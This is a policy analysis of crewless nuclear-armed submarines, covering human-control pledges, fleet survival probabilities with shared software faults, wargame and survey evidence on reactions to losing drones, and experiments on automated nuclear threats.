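In a written declaration issued at the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

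### A human decision or a human aboard

None of these promises requires anybody to be aboard. An uncrewed boat that fired only when a president's order reached it would comply with the Biden-Xi statement, since a person would have made the decision. It would probably satisfy the UN resolution too. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command and communications systems, and an uncrewed boat would carry such risks. The resolution covers the software that checks the order, but not the reactor, the steering or the locks on the missile hatches.

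The American wording is harder to satisfy because it includes carrying out the decision. On a submarine, people check the order, unlock the key and fire. If software did all three aboard, a critic could argue that no human took part in carrying out the decision. A defender could answer that officers ashore had sent the order, and that American land-based missiles also have nobody beside them. Their launch crews sit in bunkers kilometres away, connected by cable. The cable matters, though, because it lets a crew see whether a missile is ready and has received a command, while a headquarters usually can't see this on a submerged boat.

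Launching if contact is lost would break the plain meaning of nearly all the promises. A government could still claim that its leader had decided in advance by switching the system on. A British prime minister also decides in advance, by writing a letter, but a commander then has to conclude that it is time to act on it. The resolution's clause against systems that start a nuclear decision by themselves applies only to those that contain AI. RSIS takes AI here to mean systems trained on large amounts of data, which would leave out a simple timer connected to a radio.

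RSIS points out that governments have yet to agree on what human control means or how to ensure accountability when these systems are so secret. A requirement to have people aboard would be easier to check than a promise about software. Inspectors could look for bunks and a galley, and satellite images might show sailors boarding and food being loaded before a patrol. But a navy could change a launch rule in the software overnight without anyone outside noticing.

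## How crewless nuclear submarines would change behaviour in a crisis

The main argument that uncrewed boats would make a crisis safer is that a state could keep more missile submarines at sea, so a first strike would be less likely to destroy them all and an enemy would have less reason to try. But an enemy might attack a boat more readily if nobody would die, and the owner might be tempted to threaten a nuclear launch that no human commander would have to approve.

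### How many boats would survive

If an attacker has an independent chance *p* of destroying each boat at sea, the chance that at least one of *N* boats survives is

*S* = 1 − *p*ᴺ

If *p* is 50 per cent, one boat has an even chance of surviving. With two boats the chance that at least one survives is 75 per cent, and with eight it is 99.6 per cent. Most of the gain comes from the first few boats, since a second boat adds 25 percentage points and a ninth adds only 0.2.

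More boats would therefore help Britain and France, which may have only one at sea, far more than the United States, which has eight to ten. Horowitz (2026) similarly suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries with few nuclear platforms could get a more reliable second strike from uncrewed platforms that can stay out for months than from ones that often return to base.

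The United States would benefit only if its submarines became much easier to find. If *p* rose to 90 per cent, the chance that at least one boat survived would be 57 per cent with eight boats and 81 per cent with 16.

### A fault in every boat at once

If there is also a chance *c* of a common-mode failure, which disables every boat at once, the chance that at least one survives becomes

*S* = (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*ᴺ)

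This can never exceed 1 − *c*, however many boats the navy buys. The table keeps *p* at 50 per cent.

| Boats at sea | No shared fault | *c* = 1% | *c* = 5% | *c* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 92.8% | 89.1% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 94.6% | 89.6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

With five boats at sea and a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault (*c*), a sixth boat adds 1.5 percentage points, while halving *c* adds 2.4. From that point on, better testing is worth more than another submarine, provided it costs no more.

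The size of *c* depends on how often such faults appear and how long they last. If one appears every 20 years on average and the navy needs a month to find and correct it, *c* is about 0.4 per cent. If the navy needs a year, *c* is 5 per cent. A crew may notice a fault the same day, but the navy might not learn of one on a silent uncrewed boat until the end of a long patrol.

Software is a likely source of shared faults because every boat in a class would run the same code. A software error related to the International Date Line affected eight F-22 fighters at once.

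Crewed submarines also share software, missiles and bases. A flaw in the missiles, or a new sensor that could find the whole class, would disable a crewed fleet just as surely. Removing the crew therefore raises *c* only through faults that sailors could have dealt with in time. Nobody can measure the increase until an uncrewed fleet has spent years at sea, but it is unlikely to be zero.

If *c* is 1 per cent for crewed boats and 5 per cent for uncrewed ones, six uncrewed boats would be as likely as four crewed ones to have at least one boat survive. No number of uncrewed boats could match eight crewed ones.

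A mixed fleet of four crewed and four uncrewed boats would have a 99.2 per cent chance that at least one survived, compared with 98.6 per cent for eight crewed boats, because a flaw in the uncrewed boats' software would not disable the crewed ones. Two groups of four uncrewed boats with different software would have a 98.8 per cent chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since programmers who work separately still make some of the same mistakes, and both groups might carry the same missile and so share any flaw in it.

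An enemy that had found the flaw, or planted it, could exploit it deliberately by attacking while it still worked. The size of the fleet would then offer no protection. Schwartz and Horowitz cite crisis games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. A large uncrewed fleet could therefore tempt an enemy that knew of a flaw to attack, even if it deterred enemies that knew of none. An owner that suspected a break-in might also feel pressure to fire while it could still control its boats.

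### Attacking a vessel with nobody aboard

A rival could also sink or seize uncrewed boats one at a time, hoping to reduce the fleet without starting a nuclear war because the owner would not fight over machines. Most of the evidence on whether this would work comes from aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

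In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg tested whether the crew makes the difference. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams for games held at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg, *Game of Drones*, 2019). Each team played an American military planning staff and had 30 minutes to propose a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

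All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

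The result is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the probability that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is one in 35.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

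Rivals may attack more often if they expect mild retaliation. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. In the summary of a Stanford talk, also titled *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense.

The owner's behaviour could change too. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns in *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) that armed drones may make force look less risky to the state using them. A government might likewise send an uncrewed missile submarine closer to an enemy coast than a crewed one.

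### The glider and the Global Hawk

On 15 December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider, a small unarmed drone that was surveying the South China Sea. The survey ship USNS Bowditch was trying to retrieve the glider when a small boat from a Chinese submarine rescue ship took it, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The United States protested formally. An American official called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning state property that other countries may not seize, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016).

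China returned the glider to an American destroyer four days later, near the site of the seizure, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016). Spokane Public Radio's *China Returns U.S. Navy Drone Seized In South China Sea* (2016) reported that China described the talks leading to the return as "friendly". The seizure suggests that a navy may take an uncrewed vessel within sight of its owner's ship, though it would surely hesitate to take one with sailors aboard.

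On 20 June 2019, when tensions with the United States were already high, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a drone worth about $130 million. President Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the shootdown did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

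That may be right, but the United States still came close to attacking. Trump also said that he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people. A president who had not asked about deaths might have started a war over an uncrewed aircraft.

### When the vessel carries warheads

These cases probably overstate how calmly a government would react to losing an uncrewed missile submarine. One player described the Predator, which cost about $4 million, as "a mostly disposable asset". A missile submarine costs billions, and losing one would weaken its owner's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Another player said that if the United States had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft, it could have sent special forces or bombed the wreckage. A government would have a much stronger reason to do either if a rival had its nuclear warheads.

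Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring harsher responses, and expects these to come sooner from states with small fleets. This may be because each loss weakens a small fleet more. By the survival formula, with a *p* of 50 per cent and no shared fault, a state that loses one of eight boats still has a 99.2 per cent chance that at least one other will survive a first strike. A state that loses one of two has its chance cut from 75 to 50 per cent, so it would have to treat even one loss as serious.

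The owner might also not know what had happened. Everyone in the wargames knew who had shot down the aircraft, but a submarine may just stop reporting. If one uncrewed boat in ten breaks down during every 60 days at sea, and eight boats are out, the chance that at least one will break down during a month-long crisis is about 34 per cent. An owner that expects regular reports will notice the silence and may suspect an attack. If the boats send no reports, the owner will stay calm but will not know how many boats it still has.

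Removing the crew could still help to prevent a war. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people, and the United States responded with a large military mobilisation. The loss of a missile submarine with 155 sailors aboard would put far more pressure on a president to retaliate. If nobody had died, the president would have more time to find out whether an enemy attack or a mechanical fault had caused the loss.

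A country that feared losing its crewless submarines one by one could threaten nuclear retaliation for any attack on them. Few rivals would believe that a leader would risk millions of lives over a submarine with no one aboard. The leader could try to make the threat believable by letting software decide whether to retaliate.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to automated nuclear threats in three experiments, two with members of the British public and one with members of Parliament. Everyone read a story set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In one version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In a second, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does, but keeps the final decision for himself. In a third,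 a computer will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. In both nuclear versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

Members of the public read the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats, assigned at random. Members of Parliament read both nuclear threats in random order. The table compares reactions to the automated threat with reactions to the one Putin controlled.

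| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Belief that Russia would launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | higher | no clear difference | higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | no clear difference | 9 points lower | no clear difference |

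In the first experiment, the researchers stated in the story that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They left this out of the other two experiments because a real system might let a person override the computer. That made the difference between the two threats less obvious, which may be why some effects shrank.

Openly mentioning nuclear weapons raised the politicians' estimates of the chance of a Russian nuclear launch more than automation did. On average, they put it at 34 per cent after the vague warning, 38 per cent after the threat that Putin controlled and 39 per cent after the automated one.

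Oddly, the politicians became more willing to back down even though they did not find the automated threat more believable. The researchers suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects meaningful but modest, and note that many people did not change their minds. They also point out that, although intelligence agencies confirmed the system in the story, a real government has an incentive to bluff about automation and will not show an enemy the code. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see.

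A submarine is a particularly bad place for such a demonstration because its owner is trying to hide it. But a rival might find the threat easier to believe if the boat had no crew who could refuse to fire. This could work against an owner that had promised to launch only on a leader's order, because a rival could not check that promise either and might suspect that the boat would fire without one.

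None of the experiments involved submarines, and the threat was meant to protect an invasion. People might react differently to a threat that protected the threatening state's own nuclear forces. But the experiments show how nuclear threats can backfire. In the first, people who read either nuclear threat saw Russia as more dangerous, and were more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly add to these effects.

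### Mistaking one uncrewed submarine for another

Today's missile submarines are large and few, and rival navies have studied the sounds of most of them for years. Small uncrewed missile boats would be easier to confuse with drones that lay mines or carry torpedoes, especially if a navy had far more of these drones than missile boats. Outsiders already do not know exactly what China's largest uncrewed submarines are for.

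A navy trying to destroy conventional drones could therefore sink nuclear-armed ones by mistake. Suppose its enemy has 100 conventional drones and ten nuclear-armed ones, and its sonar operators identify each type correctly 90 per cent of the time. About one in 91 of the drones labelled conventional will be nuclear-armed. If the navy sinks 30 of them, the chance that at least one was carrying nuclear weapons is about 28 per cent. The owner might then conclude that a campaign against its nuclear forces had begun, even though the navy had tried to avoid one.

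The opposite mistake could be just as dangerous. A defender might think a minelayer heading for a naval base was a nuclear weapon on its way to destroy a city. Horowitz and colleagues note that even launching a delivery vehicle need not mean an attack is under way, if the vehicle can wait for a later order. A defender who detected it would have trouble telling a patrol from an attack.

An owner could reduce the confusion by giving its nuclear-armed drones a distinctive shape or sound, but that would make them easier to hunt. It might prefer some confusion, hoping that rivals would leave all its drones alone for fear of hitting a nuclear-armed one. That would protect the drones only until a rival decided it could no longer tolerate them near its coast.

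Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent clashes between the two countries' ships. Governments would share information about such systems, especially those in use. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and notes that with software it is very hard for a government to prove that its system made a mistake rather than followed an order. For missile submarines, governments could probably exchange rules of behaviour but not positions. For example, a rule that these submarines stay a set distance from other countries' coasts would make an approaching drone less alarming without revealing where the submarines were.

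### More boats and more owners

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that widespread use of autonomous weapons would open new paths to nuclear escalation and arms racing. Uncrewed missile submarines could contribute to both. Suppose a navy has four boats at sea and a rival has an even chance of destroying each one, which gives it about a 6 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the navy doubles its boats at sea to eight, the rival would need a 71 per cent chance against each boat to keep the same chance of destroying them all. If it searches at random, that takes about 77 per cent more searching. The rival might buy more drones and attack submarines to do this, and the navy might then order still more boats.

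The rival might also overestimate the fleet. A small uncrewed submarine can fit inside a shed or a floating dock, and neither its size nor the number of sailors at the base would reveal whether it carried nuclear missiles. Without a treaty that allows inspections, a cautious planner would count doubtful boats as nuclear-armed.

Cost would slow such a race, at least among the major powers. Removing the crew saves little on a submarine the size of the Columbia class, and every extra boat needs missiles and base facilities. A race to build small boats with a few short-range missiles is more plausible, but mainly between neighbours.

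Poorer nuclear states might find crewless submarines attractive. Most of Pakistan's likely targets are in India, so a battery-powered or diesel boat that could stay at sea for a few weeks might be enough to carry the cruise missile Pakistan is developing. It would need to train fewer submariners for a crewless boat, though it would need more software engineers. If the boats worked, India would find it harder to destroy Pakistan's whole arsenal, which could make both governments less hasty in a crisis. But the boats would put unguarded warheads in busy waters where the rival Indian and Pakistani navies often operate close together.

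### Which states would accept the risk

The survival formula gives some support to the prediction by Horowitz and colleagues that states unsure of their second strike will accept riskier automation. Suppose that a navy can replace each crewed boat at sea with two uncrewed ones, that each boat has an even chance of surviving an attack, and that the crewed fleet has a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault. The table shows how likely a shared fault in the uncrewed fleet would have to be for the navy to do better by keeping its crews.

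| Crewed boats at sea | Uncrewed boats that would replace them | Highest acceptable chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 21% |
| 4 | 8 | 7% |
| 8 | 16 | 1.4% |

A state with one boat at sea could tolerate software with a one-in-three chance of disabling its whole force, while a state with eight would need software almost as dependable as its crews. This calculation considers only survival. A leader who also worried about losing a warhead or launching one by mistake would accept less risk, but much of the harm from an accidental launch would fall on other countries.

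Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as the states most likely to be tempted. He adds that autocratic leaders may want fewer soldiers between themselves and the weapons, because soldiers can disobey. But he also sees reasons for doubt, since leaders generally want to control whether a conflict escalates and armed forces want weapons that work. He thinks the danger would be greatest if enthusiasm for a new system led a government to deploy it before it was reliable.

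The record so far is mixed. Perimeter and Poseidon fit the prediction, since Moscow developed both because it feared it might be unable to retaliate. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack, while American officials worried more about a false alarm. One would expect this difference if the less secure state were more willing to trust an automatic warning.

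Britain does not fit the pattern, because it may have only one boat at sea yet leaves more to its crews' judgement than the United States does. North Korea fits only in part, because its law provides for automatic retaliation but its new missile submarine is designed to carry a crew.

Mistaken fears can also change how a state behaves. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government which wrongly believes that new technology has exposed its nuclear forces may put them on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them. A country that boasts of its submarine-hunting drones could therefore push a weaker rival towards riskier automation, even if the drones could not find the rival's submarines.
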